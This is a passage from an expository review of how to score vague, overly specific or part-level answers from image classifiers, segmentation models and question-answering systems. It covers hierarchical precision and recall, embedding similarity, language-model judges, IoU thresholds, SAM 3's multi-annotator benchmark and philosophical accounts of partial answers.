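Some true answers don't fit well anywhere in any single taxonomy. Norway spruces are evergreen, but so are hollies, which are broadleaf trees, and larches are conifers that shed their needles. If a taxonomy divides trees into conifers and broadleaves, "evergreen" fits under neither. If "evergreen" is added beside them as a third kind of tree, it gets a precision of 0.80 as an answer for the Norway spruce, as if a fifth of this true answer were false.

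One solution is to let a kind have several parents. The ancestor-set formulas still work unchanged, and "evergreen" gets a precision of 1.00 if it is added as a second parent of Norway spruce. But Norway spruce then has eight ancestors instead of seven, so the recall of "conifer" falls from 0.71 to 0.63. Each true classification added for the spruce makes the other true answers look vaguer. This seems less harmful than marking a true answer false, particularly if one reads precision separately.

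### Can text similarity replace the tree?

A much simpler method is to ignore the taxonomy and measure how close the answer is to the label in wording or meaning. Many graders do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested nine similarity measures against their two trees. They drew 100,000 pairs of nodes, each including a leaf node, and compared how each measure ranked the pairs with how hierarchical precision ranked them. They repeated the test for recall, using only pairs in which the broader category included the narrower one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

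The highest score in any of the tests was 0.49, from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, when it compared an image of the labelled species with the other name. For precision on the species tree, none of the eight text-only measures exceeded 0.18. The embedding model Sentence-BERT scored 0.02 there and 0.34 on the Wikidata tree of foods, cars, landmarks and other things. Similarity scores therefore carry some information about how vague a true answer is, but almost none about whether a species name comes from the wrong branch.

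The likely reason is that embeddings measure relatedness, and false answers are often closely related to the truth. When Kisel and colleagues looked for the ImageNet classes nearest to "lens cap" in one embedding space, they got "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap". The neighbours of "computer keyboard" included "typewriter keyboard", a different object, and "keyboard space bar", a part of the same one. A score based on distance would give all of these some credit merely for being related to the right label.

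Comparing the answer directly with the image has similar problems. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* that models like CLIP can score a detailed false caption higher than a short true one. In their example, "a dog and cow lying together on an orange couch" may score higher than "a picture with a dog" on a photo where only the second caption is true.

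Xu and colleagues also found that these models recognise broad kinds poorly when given the broad name. They added 820 broader labels to ImageNet and measured how well each model's scores ranked the right images above the others, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest model reached 32.7. When they instead gave each broad kind the highest score of any of the finest classes below it, so that "feline" took its score from "leopard" or "lion", the result rose to 74.9. This method improved results for 775 of the 820 labels. A grader that uses image similarity to recognise broad answers should probably adopt it, since it takes little extra computation.

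### Placing free text on the tree

If similarity alone doesn't work, the grader has to decide which node the model's words refer to. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues combined string rules with CLIP similarity as follows:

1. Remove capitals and punctuation, then compute the similarity between the output and every node name.
2. If one of the ten most similar names appears word for word in the output, choose it. If none does, try all the other names.
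3. If that fails, look for a node name that shares four words in a row with the output, then three, then two.
4. If there is still no match and the best candidates are nearly tied, choose the narrowest ancestor that at least four of the top ten have in common.
5. Otherwise, choose the most similar name.

When several nodes qualify at the same step, the procedure selects the most specific one. It always returns a node, even when the answer has no place on the tree.

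The procedure found the right node for 47.1% of the hand-placed outputs. CLIP's text similarity alone found it for only 30.3%, so much of the accuracy comes from the string rules. Misplaced outputs usually landed near the right node, and the average hF between the automatic and manual positions was 0.80.

An answer placed near the correct point in the taxonomy can still get the wrong score. In examples published by Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, GPT-4 answered "Crane" for a blue crane, and the procedure placed the answer at "pelicans, herons, ibises, and allies", a different order of birds. The answer was correct and deserved a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75, but it got 0.80 and 0.50. The procedure placed "Strawberry poison frog", for a strawberry poison-dart frog, at "animals". Other errors raise the model's score. "Butterfly" for a Texan crescent went to "brush-footed butterflies",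 the family the species belongs to, so the model got credit for detail it hadn't given.

### What happened to the model rankings

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues then ranked eight models: GPT-4 and seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. All are now several generations old, so the rankings matter only as a demonstration of the measure.

On photos of species, the eight models ranked very differently by hF than by exact match. LLaVA named the exact species for 0.4% of the photos, the lowest share, but came third by hF. QwenVL-Chat rose from fifth to first. GPT-4 had by far the most exact matches, at 14.4%, but came second by hF. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4 giving more answers that were specific but wrong, while LLaVA gave answers that were vague but correct.

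That is plausible, but the published precision figures can't be right. On the other dataset, GPT-4 gave the exact label for 78.9% of the images. An exact answer has a precision of 1.00, so the average should be around 0.79 or higher, but the table gives 0.168. On the species photos, all the labels are at the tips of a tree of uniform depth, where precision can't be lower than recall. The researchers note this property themselves, yet their table shows precision well below recall for all eight models. Whatever the cause, the error also affects hF, so the new rankings by precision and hF need recalculating before anybody relies on them. The recall figures look consistent with the definition. By recall, GPT-4 stays first on both datasets, and LLaVA rises only from eighth to seventh on species.

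Even with correct figures, mapping errors would make small differences hard to trust. The best and worst models were 0.05 apart in hF on the species photos, while the automatic positions fell short of the manual ones by 0.20 on average. These errors may not cancel out between models, because models phrase their answers differently and the string rules are sensitive to phrasing.

The two measures are more useful for comparing the same model under different instructions. When the researchers asked for the most specific answer, most of the models that responded to the instruction gained recall on species and lost precision, whereas GPT-4 improved on both. The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite a prompt for a bird classifier over 30 rounds, telling it to keep precision near 1 before raising recall. They call this a toy example, and they used only 20 photos for tuning and 200 for testing. Still,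 it is sensible to want a classifier to avoid false answers first and then be as informative as it can, and plain accuracy doesn't measure whether it does this.

### Letting a language model judge

Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, did without a taxonomy. They asked 13 models "What type of object is in this image?" on ten datasets and scored each answer in four ways:

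- text inclusion: whether the label appears in the answer
- Llama inclusion: whether a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, accepts the answer as correct
- semantic similarity: how close the whole answer is to the label in Sentence-BERT's embedding space
- concept similarity: the same, but for whichever part of the answer is closest to the label

The four scores differ most on the two very fine-grained datasets, where the labels are aircraft models and the make, model and year of cars. The larger version of LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.0% by text inclusion, but the judge accepted 76.7% of its answers. It ranked first of the 13 models by the judge's score and last by concept similarity. Presumably it mostly gave answers like "car", which the judge accepted. The smaller Qwen2-VL model included the exact label in 12.9% of its answers, more than any other model, but the judge accepted only 60.7%.

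So a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts has the opposite bias to hF, because it can score a vague answer above a specific attempt. CLIP scored 51.7% on the same datasets when it chose from the list of exact names, but LLaVA-OneVision's 76.7% doesn't show that it recognises cars better than CLIP.

The judge was also inconsistent about vagueness. It accepted "food" for a caprese salad but rejected "handheld device" for a cellphone. The embedding scores erred the other way on the salad, placing the wrong answer "creamy sauce" closer to the label than "food". Embedding scores also depend on the length of the answer. CaSED, an older system that answers in a few words, had the highest semantic similarity, which Conti and colleagues attribute to its brevity.

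Because each score fails differently, Conti and colleagues combined two. The judge's verdict divides answers into correct and wrong, and a concept similarity threshold of 0.6, which they call arbitrary, divides them into specific and generic. For example, "dog" for a pug is correct but generic, while "pug" for a pomeranian is wrong but specific. The "wrong and generic" group is misleadingly named, since it contains any wrong answer that is far from the label in meaning, including their example of "sofa" for a dalmatian, which isn't generic.

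They ran a tagging model, which lists what an image contains, to check whether the answers in that group described something else in the picture. Depending on the model tested, 30% to 60% of the wrong answers matched one of the tags almost exactly. This fits the relabelling of ImageNet, where a third of the photos had several valid labels. The tag matches are weaker evidence, though, because no person checked the tags, and a match shows at best that the object is present. "Sofa" may be true of the photo without adequately answering a question about the main object.

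### Is the model vague, or is the question?

"Car" is a good answer to "What type of object is in this image?" If the grading requires the model year, the question should ask for it. When Conti and colleagues replaced "object" with words such as "flower", "aircraft" or "car", an average of 12.5% of the generic answers became specific. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model gained 29 percentage points in correct and specific answers. Adding "Be specific" made every model worse, increasing both generic and specific wrong answers.

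The same instruction worked better with a newer model. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* tested Qwen2.5-VL on the two very fine-grained datasets. Adding "be specific" to the prompt cut the share of generic answers from 74.5% to 45.6%, while wrong answers rose only from 8.1% to 11.0%. Low recall can therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model's knowledge, and two models' recall is comparable only if the prompt made the required level of detail clear to both.

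The same paper replaces the yes-or-no judge with one that sorts answers into six ordered categories: wrong, abstained, generic, less specific than the label, specific, and more specific than the label. "Dog" for a samoyed is generic, while "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler is less specific. The researchers then calculate correctness, the share of answers that are not wrong, and specificity, the average score of those answers. Abstaining scores 0.25, a generic answer 0.50, a less specific one 0.75, and a specific or more specific one 1.00.

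This design avoids several problems with trees. It needs no taxonomy, an inserted level can't change the score, and an answer finer than the label counts as fully correct. The judge draws the line between "generic" and "less specific" by taste, but that seems no more arbitrary than the number of levels in a taxonomy.

The researchers also report the harmonic mean of correctness and specificity, and it has much the same weakness as hF. A program that always answered "car" or "aircraft" would have a correctness of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.50, for a mean of 0.67. On the very fine-grained datasets, three of the four general-purpose models they tested scored lower than that with the standard prompt, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 0.69. Reading these scores as marks out of one makes the models seem far better at recognising cars and aircraft than they are.

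### Newer ways of mapping

Work from 2026 has improved the mapping from free descriptions to classes for lists without a tree, such as ImageNet's. Earlier researchers searched the descriptions for class names and found that models always did worse when describing a photo freely than when choosing from a list. Kisel and colleagues instead used newer embedding models to find the class nearest to each description, and two of the four models they could test both ways then scored higher with free description. Qwen3-VL, for instance, scored 68.7% with free description and 63.9% when choosing from the list, with every unlisted answer counted as wrong.

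Better mapping probably explains much of the change, but perhaps not all of it. The prompt for free descriptions included examples that showed the model how much detail to give. The researchers also chose the embedding model that produced the highest accuracy for each model, which slightly inflates the scores.

It is hard to tell how often the new mapping errs. When models had the class list but answered outside it, the nearest class was a valid label for 31% of InternVL3.5's answers and 39% of Qwen3-VL's. The rest include wrong answers, which a mapping should not make correct. The mapping may also give credit for some wrong answers. For example, GPT-4o answered "seagull" for a photo of an albatross. ImageNet has no seagull class, so if the nearest class is "albatross", the mapping counts the mistake as correct.

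Another option is to count the answers that don't fit the list instead of forcing them onto it. The study of medieval illustrations reports the share of outputs outside its vocabulary separately, so readers can see how many answers the main score leaves out. It calls these outputs hallucinations, which is too harsh a term for a good synonym.

Comparisons between models would benefit most from a larger sample of outputs placed in the taxonomy by hand. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues checked 416 outputs from eight models, or about 50 per model, which is too few to show whether the mapping treats one model's phrasing worse than another's. A few hundred per model would be enough to estimate that, and checking them would not take much work because each output is only a few words long.

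## Where does an object end, and does naming a part count?

A classifier only names what is in a photo. A detector also draws a box around each object, and a segmentation model marks the object's pixels, which together form a mask. To grade a box or a mask, the grader has to judge where the object ends as well as what it is, and careful people disagree about both.

Naming or outlining a part should count only when the task asks for the part, because a part is a different object from the whole. When it is unclear where an object ends, as with a mirror and its frame, the fairest method in use is to collect several annotations and accept a match with any of them. Metrics that give partial credit for related names are riskier, because they can score a false name above a valid outline.

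### How overlap becomes a score

Most graders compare two regions by intersection over union (IoU). If P is the set of pixels the model marked and G is the set the annotator marked, then IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|. Identical regions score 1, and regions that share no pixels score 0.

Suppose a mirror has 80 by 80 cm of glass in a frame that measures 100 by 100 cm on the outside. One person takes "mirror" to mean the glass, and another includes the frame. The smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one, so the IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger, or 6,400 / 10,000 = 0.64.

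Benchmarks usually mark this number as a pass or a fail at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and average the results. An IoU of 0.64 passes three of them (0.50, 0.55 and 0.60). A model that includes the frame therefore scores 0.3 if the annotator left it out, although both readings are ordinary English. If the frame were only 2 cm wide, the IoU would be 0.91 and the model would pass nine thresholds. The penalty therefore depends on the frame's width, even though the width doesn't make either reading more reasonable.

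Annotation habits can matter even more. *LangHOPS* (2025), which presents a model for segmenting objects and their parts, reports that the model tends to copy the outlining style of its training data. It marked every pixel inside the circle of a bicycle wheel, although the test dataset followed a different style. If the test annotators had marked only the tyre and rim, a band 4 cm wide on a wheel with a radius of 35 cm, the IoU would be 0.22. The model would then fail at every threshold, despite having found and named the wheel correctly.

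### A wheel is not a kind of bicycle

Hierarchical precision and recall give "tree" credit for a spruce because a spruce is a tree. The same reasoning doesn't apply to parts, because a wheel is not a bicycle. A program that accepted each wheel as a bicycle would count two bicycles in a photo of one.

Naming a part also changes the mask, whereas using a broader name for the whole object doesn't. A canoe has the same mask whether it is labeled "canoe" or "boat". The mask for "wheel" covers only part of the mask for "bicycle". If it covers a quarter, the IoU between them is 0.25.

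"Part of" also has several meanings. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, sorted the ordinary English uses into six kinds. Three of them come up constantly in photos:

| Relation | Example | How the outlines relate |
|---|---|---|
| Component of an object | pedal and bike | the component covers a limited region of the object |
| Member of a collection | ship and fleet | the members together make up the collection |
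| Material of an object | steel and car | the material may cover most of the object |

The other three are a portion of a mass (a slice of pie), a feature of an activity (paying when shopping) and a place within an area (the Everglades in Florida).

IoU doesn't distinguish these relations. If steel makes up 72% of a car's visible surface, a mask of the steel passes five of the ten thresholds as a mask of the car. With collections, two annotations can cover the same pixels and still score 0 against each other. If one annotator outlines five equal broccoli florets separately and another outlines the whole head as one object, each floret has an IoU of only 0.2 with the head, which is below every threshold.

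Part-whole relations also don't chain the way kinds do. A Norway spruce is a conifer and a conifer is a tree, so a Norway spruce is a tree. But although a professor's nose is part of the professor and the professor is part of the faculty, the nose is not part of the faculty. *An ODP for Winston's Taxonomy Of Part-Whole Relations* (2018) uses a similar example to explain why a database should store each relation separately. A grader that built ancestor sets from a single "part of" link would treat the faculty as an ancestor of the nose and give credit for nonsensical answers.

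Researchers have not settled how many kinds of part-whole relation there are. In *An empirical taxonomy of part-whole relations* (1988), people sorted examples into groups and named each group. They put car and wheel in the same major type as forest and tree, though in different subtypes, and treated a cup and its china as a separate major type. For grading, it matters whether somebody asked for a component (the wheel), a member (the tree) or a material (the china).

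### Three annotators instead of one

Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, is an open-vocabulary model. A user types a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model returns a mask for every matching object. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *SAM 3* that allowing open-ended phrases makes the task ambiguous. A "mouse" can be an animal or a device, people disagree about what counts as "large", and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. Designers of older benchmarks reduced such problems by choosing and defining their classes carefully, which is impossible when users can type anything.

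For their main image benchmark, SA-Co/Gold, they had three experts annotate items independently, without seeing the model's masks. The scoring then works as follows:

1. Keep only the predictions in which the model's confidence is above 0.5.
2. Pair the predicted masks with the annotated ones so that the total IoU is as high as possible.
3. At each of the ten thresholds, count a pair that reaches the threshold as a true positive (TP), any other prediction as a false positive (FP) and an annotated mask without a partner as a false negative (FN). Compute F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
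4. Repeat this for each of the three annotations and keep the one that gives the best F1.
5. Pool the counts over all images that contain the object, and average the resulting F1 over the thresholds.
6. Multiply by 100 and by a correlation that measures how well the model judges whether the object is in the image at all.

Step 4 changes how a model should handle the mirror. Suppose half of all people include the frame. With only one annotation, a model that picks one reading scores 1.0 half the time and 0.3 the other half, an average of 0.65. Returning both masks always gives one perfect match and one false positive, for a slightly higher score of 0.67. If the annotations include both readings, picking either one scores 1.0, while returning both still scores 0.67.

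Carion and colleagues saw this kind of hedging when they trained the model without any special treatment of ambiguity. It tended to return several valid but conflicting masks, which they attributed to training data that contained both readings. They added a module with two "experts". Each training step updates only the expert with the smaller error, so each specialises in one reading, and a small classifier predicts which one to use. This cut the number of overlapping objects by 15%. To find nested masks, they divided the area of the intersection by the area of the smaller mask instead of by the area of the union. For the mirror, this gives 1.0 because one mask lies wholly inside the other.

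Three annotators will still miss rarer interpretations. If one person in ten would include the frame, at least one of three annotators will include it only 27% of the time, so a model that includes it will usually score 0.3.

The annotators also let Carion and colleagues estimate how well people agree:

| Comparison on SA-Co/Gold | Score |
|---|---|
| Two people, best-agreeing pair (items with three annotations) | 76.2 |
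| Two people, random pair (same items) | 55.5 |
| People, whole benchmark | 72.8 |
| SAM 3, whole benchmark | 54.1 |
| OWLv2, the strongest earlier model tested | 24.6 |

Trained annotators given the same phrase and photo agree far less than one might expect. They differ on where borders lie, how many objects there are (houses, broccoli, swim fins) and whether the phrase applies at all (a "Jeep"). Carion and colleagues interpret the 21-point gap between the best and random pairs as a sign that the task is inherently ambiguous. That is plausible, but choosing the best of three comparisons would raise the score even if annotators differed only because they were careless, so the gap does not measure ambiguity alone.

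SAM 3 reaches 74% of the human score. That human score is generous, because for each item with three annotations it uses the two people who agreed best, and no individual annotator achieved it. SAM 3's 54.1 and the random pair's 55.5 also don't show that the model is as good as a typical annotator, because only the model's score uses the best of three annotations.

The protocol covers only part of the benchmark. In about 84% of the image-phrase pairs, the phrase names something that is absent from the image, and the hardest of these pairs have only one label. If the only annotator decided that a car was not a Jeep, a model that outlines it for the phrase "Jeep" is marked wrong. The video benchmark also has one annotation per phrase. When Carion and colleagues collected extra annotations for its smart-glasses videos, people scored 73.5 on the best pair of annotations and 53.4 on a random pair,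 so a model with a different but valid reading of a phrase probably loses many points there.

### Judging only what people checked

LVIS had dealt with overlapping names six years earlier by grading each category only in photos that people had checked for it. For each category, Gupta and colleagues collected a positive set of photos, in which annotators outlined the instances, and a negative set, in which they confirmed that there were none. If an object is labeled "vehicle" and nobody checked the photo for cars, the output "car" doesn't affect the score. This avoids a false rejection, and nobody has to decide whether "car" is right.

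LVIS handles synonyms by making each category a WordNet synset, so "backpack" and "rucksack" are one category from the start. It recorded a category for a photo only after two people had independently chosen it.

Under LVIS's rules, a detector does best by outputting every correct name for an object, from broad to narrow. If it finds a canoe, it should report both "canoe" and "boat", because the grader may be checking either. If it reports only "canoe", as most people would, it misses a boat in any photo where annotators also outlined the canoe under "boat". In SAM 3's training data, every object labelled "canoe" is likewise also labelled "boat". The same rule would not work for parts, because labelling every wheel "bicycle" would fill the dataset with false labels.

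### Credit for synonyms and broader names

Many open-vocabulary models assign one class to every pixel. The usual score is mean IoU, which *OpenSeg-R* (2025) defines as the average IoU across all classes. It gives no credit for related names. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP* (2022) shows a building that the model labeled "skyscraper", which the standard protocol counts as an error. Predicting "road" for "rail" looks more like an ordinary mistake, since a road is not a rail, though the paper presents it as a similar case of ambiguity.

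Liu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Vocabulary Segmentation with Semantic-Assisted Calibration*, proposed a more tolerant measure called semantic-guided IoU (SG-IoU). The dataset ADE20K has separate classes for "chair", "armchair" and "swivel chair", and they argue that a model that calls an armchair a chair has understood it well enough. They listed the synonyms and parents of each class by hand. For a class q with synonyms and parents Q:

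- SG-IoU(q) = (|P_q ∩ G_q| + β · |P_Q ∩ G_q|) / |P_q ∪ G_q|
- β = (|P_Q ∩ G_q| + |P_Q ∩ G_Q|) / |P_Q|

P is the set of pixels the model assigned to a class, and G is the set of pixels that have that label. The factor β is the share of the pixels the model called "chair" that show a chair or an armchair. It is meant to stop a model from raising its score by overusing the parent name.

SG-IoU can give a model a perfect score for a category it never predicted. Suppose a test contains 300 pixels of plain chair and 100 of armchair, and a model labels all 400 "chair". Its ordinary IoU for "armchair" is 0. Every pixel it labelled "chair" shows a chair or an armchair, so β is 1 and its SG-IoU for "armchair" is 100 / 100 = 1.00. That may be fine for a robot that needs to avoid furniture, but not for somebody making an inventory of it.

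The rule also works in only one direction. A model gets credit for answering "chair" when the label is "armchair", because chair is the parent category, but it gets no credit for answering "skyscraper" when the label is "building", even if the building is a skyscraper.

SG-IoU made little difference. For five models on three versions of existing benchmarks, it raised scores by 0.3 to 2.1 points and did not change the models' ranking. On the 150-class version of ADE20K, the researchers' own model rose from 33.5 to 34.2. Either few of the errors involved synonyms or parent categories, or the handmade list missed many of them.

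Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Stepping Out of Similar Semantic Space for Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* that such lists take work and introduce uncertainty. Their benchmark, OpenBench, has 286 categories and avoids including both a fine category and its broad counterpart. A model can't lose points for answering "door" instead of "double door" if only one of them is on the list. This is simpler than a new metric, but it helps only when the model chooses from a list.

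### Models that make up their own labels

Some systems segment an image and name the regions without a list of labels to choose from. Rewatbowornwong, Chatthee and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-guidance Segmentation Using Zero Segment Labels*, note that such a system might output "cat's nose" where the dataset has "cat", and that the level of detail in a dataset's labels is more or less arbitrary. They map each region to one of the dataset's labels before computing IoU, using either the label closest in meaning to the system's own words or the label that best matches the image region. With the second method, the score no longer depends on the name the system gave. They then check the new labels with a similarity threshold or with human judges.

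They count "wheel" for "car" among the differences of granularity that the mapping should handle. The result then depends on how the grader groups pixels. If it compares object by object, a wheel relabelled "car" fails because it still has the outline of a wheel. If it pools all pixels of a class, a system that separately outlined the wheels, doors and windows could get full credit for the car once the mapping had renamed them all. Pooling is therefore a fair way to test whether a system finds where the cars are, but it can't test whether the system counts them correctly.

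Mapping also discards detail. *3D-AVS* (Wei, Ülger and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that labels laser scans of streets, which used 671 categories on a dataset that has 16. The system might label objects "building" or "signboard" where the dataset uses "manmade", and mapping both names to "manmade" hides the fact that the system distinguished them. The paper proposes measuring how well each name matches the scanned points in CLIP's embedding space, without reference labels. This keeps the detail but replaces the annotator's ontology with CLIP's and introduces CLIP's tendency to favor detailed false captions.

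### Renaming the classes

Another approach is to fix the names in the benchmark. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Renovating Names in Open-Vocabulary Segmentation Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 each class name and the nouns that appeared most often in captions of the relevant photos, and asked for better names. A second model, the "renaming model", then chose the best name for each outlined region. This expanded ADE20K's 150 class names to 578.

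Five people checked the names in the test sets. They kept the model's first choice for 68% of regions and one of its top three for 92%. In a separate survey, 20 researchers preferred the new names to the originals 82% of the time. But a preferred name can still be false. The model named one person an "engineer", probably because of the clothing, according to the paper.

The new names raised scores even without retraining. FC-CLIP, a segmentation model, scored 24.30 in panoptic quality on ADE20K when prompted with the original names and 27.90 with the new ones. Panoptic quality measures how well a model finds, names and outlines regions. The model and photos were the same, so some of FC-CLIP's apparent weakness came from how the benchmark phrased its classes.

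When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on COCO photos with renamed classes, its ADE20K score rose from 25.61 to 27.98. Training with synonyms that GPT-4 produced from the class names alone lowered the score to 15.56. Synonyms chosen without reference to the photos can therefore give worse results than the original names.

### When partial credit hides an error

Huang and colleagues also used "open" metrics, which give partial credit based on the similarity S between a pixel's labelled class name and the name the model predicts. When the names differ, the pixel counts as S of a true positive and 1 − S of a false negative for the labelled class, and as 1 − S of a false positive for the predicted class.

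This raised FC-CLIP's score from 24.30 to 27.04 with the original names, and from 27.90 to 58.25 with the new ones. The researchers conclude that many of the model's errors are "benign". Under the original classes, for instance, the grader can't distinguish one confusion of a rug with a floor from another. With the new names, it can treat calling an "area rug" a "floor rug" as a much less serious error than calling it a "concrete floor".

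The example is convincing, but the doubled score isn't good evidence of how many errors are benign. The researchers measured similarity with FastText word embeddings, and they had told GPT-4 to build new names around the original class name. Many of the names therefore share a word, which probably makes them look similar. The researchers also averaged similarities over sets of names for the original names but compared individual pairs for the new ones. On mean IoU, the same change of metric raised FC-CLIP's score only from 37.05 to 48.31.

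Related names can also describe entirely different things. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) describes a user asking SAM 3 for an "ECG monitor" in a photo that contained none. SAM 3 outlined an iMac. A language model checked the mask, detected the mistake and tried "patient monitor", which returned no masks. It then correctly reported that the object was absent.

Suppose a model perfectly outlines an object labeled "computer monitor" but names it "ECG monitor". Under an open metric, if the similarity between the two names is, say, 0.7, the IoU for "computer monitor" is 0.70 instead of 0. A model that named the screen correctly but outlined only 70% of it would get the same score. The false answer also scores higher than the valid reading of "mirror" that includes the frame, which has an IoU of 0.64.

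*TAG* (2026), a study of how to adapt SAM 3 to new kinds of images, found that SAM 3's mistakes on those images were mostly whole objects that it outlined accurately but put in the wrong category, or whole objects that it suppressed because its confidence was too low. Carion and colleagues found something similar on their own benchmark, where SAM 3's score rose from 54.0 to 61.2 when a separate language model judged whether the requested object was present. A metric that is lenient about names therefore understates SAM 3's most common errors.

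### Do models outline the whole when asked for a part?

Models are poor at outlining parts, but the headline scores don't show how often they outline the whole object instead. *PARTONOMY* (Blume, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions and draw masks, using a new test set with 862 part labels for 534 kinds of object, including the spraying rig of an agricultural plane. One of the models, LISA-13B, had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 5.9%. It could have scored this low by masking the whole object, masking the wrong place or producing no mask. In the paper's example of a banana boat, the earlier models produced no part masks.

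A separate multiple-choice test covers the names of parts. With free answers, a model might answer "clip" where the annotators wrote "clamp", or name a real part that nobody had annotated. Each question instead offers one correct list of visible parts and four wrong lists, made by adding, removing or replacing parts. This keeps correct answers from being marked wrong for their wording, but it means the model never has to divide the object into parts on its own.

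There are reasons to expect models to mistakenly give the whole object instead of the part. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tests whether models can identify parts from small patches of an image. It notes that the whole object easily draws attention away from its parts, and that a part may be unrecognisable without the object around it. Training data add another bias. *LangHOPS* describes a dataset that outlines animals' heads but not their eyes, so a model trained only on it has no example of where an eye ends.

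If a dataset has masks for both parts and wholes, a grader could identify these errors by measuring the share of the part that the model's mask covers and the share of the mask that belongs to the part. If a model marks the entire bicycle when asked for a wheel that makes up a quarter of it, the shares are 100% and 25%, and the mask has an IoU of 1.0 with the bicycle. A missing mask covers 0% of the wheel, while a sloppy outline of the right wheel might score 80% on both measures.

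The same check would help with names. Huang and colleagues found that when a model mislabeled churches as walls, the label was "brick wall" about a third of the time. Many of the pixels with that label may in fact show a brick wall. With masks of the churches' walls, a grader could record that the model had labeled a part of the building, whereas a similarity score would only measure how close the words "church" and "brick wall" are.

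## When is a broader or narrower answer to a question correct?

Written answers raise the same problem as photo labels. "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both true answers to "When was Barack Obama born?", but a benchmark usually stores only one of them.

A broader answer is correct if it is true and gives as much detail as the question calls for. A narrower answer is correct if its extra detail is also true, but a grader with only a coarse reference label can't check that detail. Many questions don't say how much detail they call for, and the best remedy is to state it in the question. If the question doesn't say, a grader should record a true but coarse answer separately from a wrong one, but shouldn't give it full credit, because coarse answers are easier to guess.

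### Questions as partitions

Groenendijk and Stokhof's *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984) treats a question as a division of all the ways the world might be into cells that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. For the question "On which day was Obama born?", each cell contains every possibility in which he was born on a particular day. A complete answer picks out one cell, while a partial answer rules out some cells but leaves several open.

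"1961" is a complete answer to "In which year was Obama born?" but only a partial answer to "On which day was Obama born?", because it leaves 365 possible days. The second question divides the possibilities more finely, since each day falls within a single year. "When was Obama born?" could mean either. The answer stored in a benchmark, "1961" or "August 4, 1961", determines which question the model is graded on and therefore which true answers are adequate, but usually nobody tells the model which one it is.

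If a question asks for the year, "August 4, 1961" is still a complete answer. Groenendijk and Stokhof call such answers overinformative and rank them below answers that give only what the question asks for, but don't treat them as wrong. In inquisitive semantics, a newer theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions*, any statement that resolves the question is an answer, even if it gives more information than the question asks for.

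Philosophers disagree more about vague answers. One of the encyclopedia's examples is the reply "Someone over three inches tall was the President of the USA in 1978" to the question of who was president that year. Most theorists say this is not an answer, but the philosopher David Braun counts it as a correct one. A grader that accepted every true statement on the topic would be applying Braun's view, and a model could pass its test without knowing the specific answers.

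How specific an answer should be often depends on what the asker wants to do. *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy, 2003) repeats an earlier example in which Jill is in Helsinki and somebody asks if she knows where she is. "Helsinki" is good enough if she is stepping off a plane, but not if she is stepping out of a taxi. On van Rooy's account, an answer resolves the asker's problem if one action is at least as good as every other in all the possibilities the answer leaves open. The birth year "1961" is enough for somebody checking whether Obama was old enough to vote in the 1980 presidential election, since everyone born that year had turned 18 by then. Somebody filling in a form that requires his full date of birth needs the day and month too.

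The philosopher John Searle distinguished real questions, where the speaker wants information, from exam questions, where the speaker wants the hearer to display knowledge. Benchmark questions are exam questions, because the examiner already knows the answer and doesn't need it to make a decision. The examiner wants to find out how much the model knows. That is a reason to ask for detail, but it doesn't settle how much, so a fair examiner has to specify the level of detail required.

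### How much did string matching miss?

In 2023, researchers still mostly graded answers by comparing strings. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked by hand what this missed. They ran 12 question-answering systems on 301 questions from a popular benchmark, which produced 1,490 distinct answers. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system it came from or whether it was the stored one. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those. In the end, 493 answers were correct but matched no stored answer. The main causes were:

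| Cause | Share of the 493 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different wording | 50.3% | "s block" and "s-block" |
| Question with many acceptable answers | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the US flag got its 50th star |
| Ambiguous question or wrong stored answer | 14% | "K'iche" stored as the largest ethnic group in Mexico |

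The 15% is about 74 answers, or 5% of all the systems' answers. It also depends on how answers are categorized. The researchers put "1524" and "the 16th century" under numerical equivalence, although the second is plainly less specific.

Some of these answers name a larger place instead of a smaller one. Asked where the Citrus Bowl takes place, a system can answer "Camping World Stadium" or "Orlando, Florida". The broader answer is true because whatever happens in the stadium also happens in Orlando, even though the stadium is a part of the city and not a kind of city. Naming the whole instead of the part doesn't always work, since it is wrong to call a wheel a bicycle.

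Questions with many acceptable answers don't fit the partition account well. That account allows only one complete true answer, which for "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" would be a list of every shop that sells one. As van Rooy points out, most people who ask this want to know of just one shop. A grader with an incomplete list of shops will reject good answers, however detailed they are.

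These failures changed the ranking. Without example questions, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. With examples, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgement, which moved it ahead of all the other systems. Most of the difference between the two measures came from wording rather than granularity.

### Ordered lists of answers

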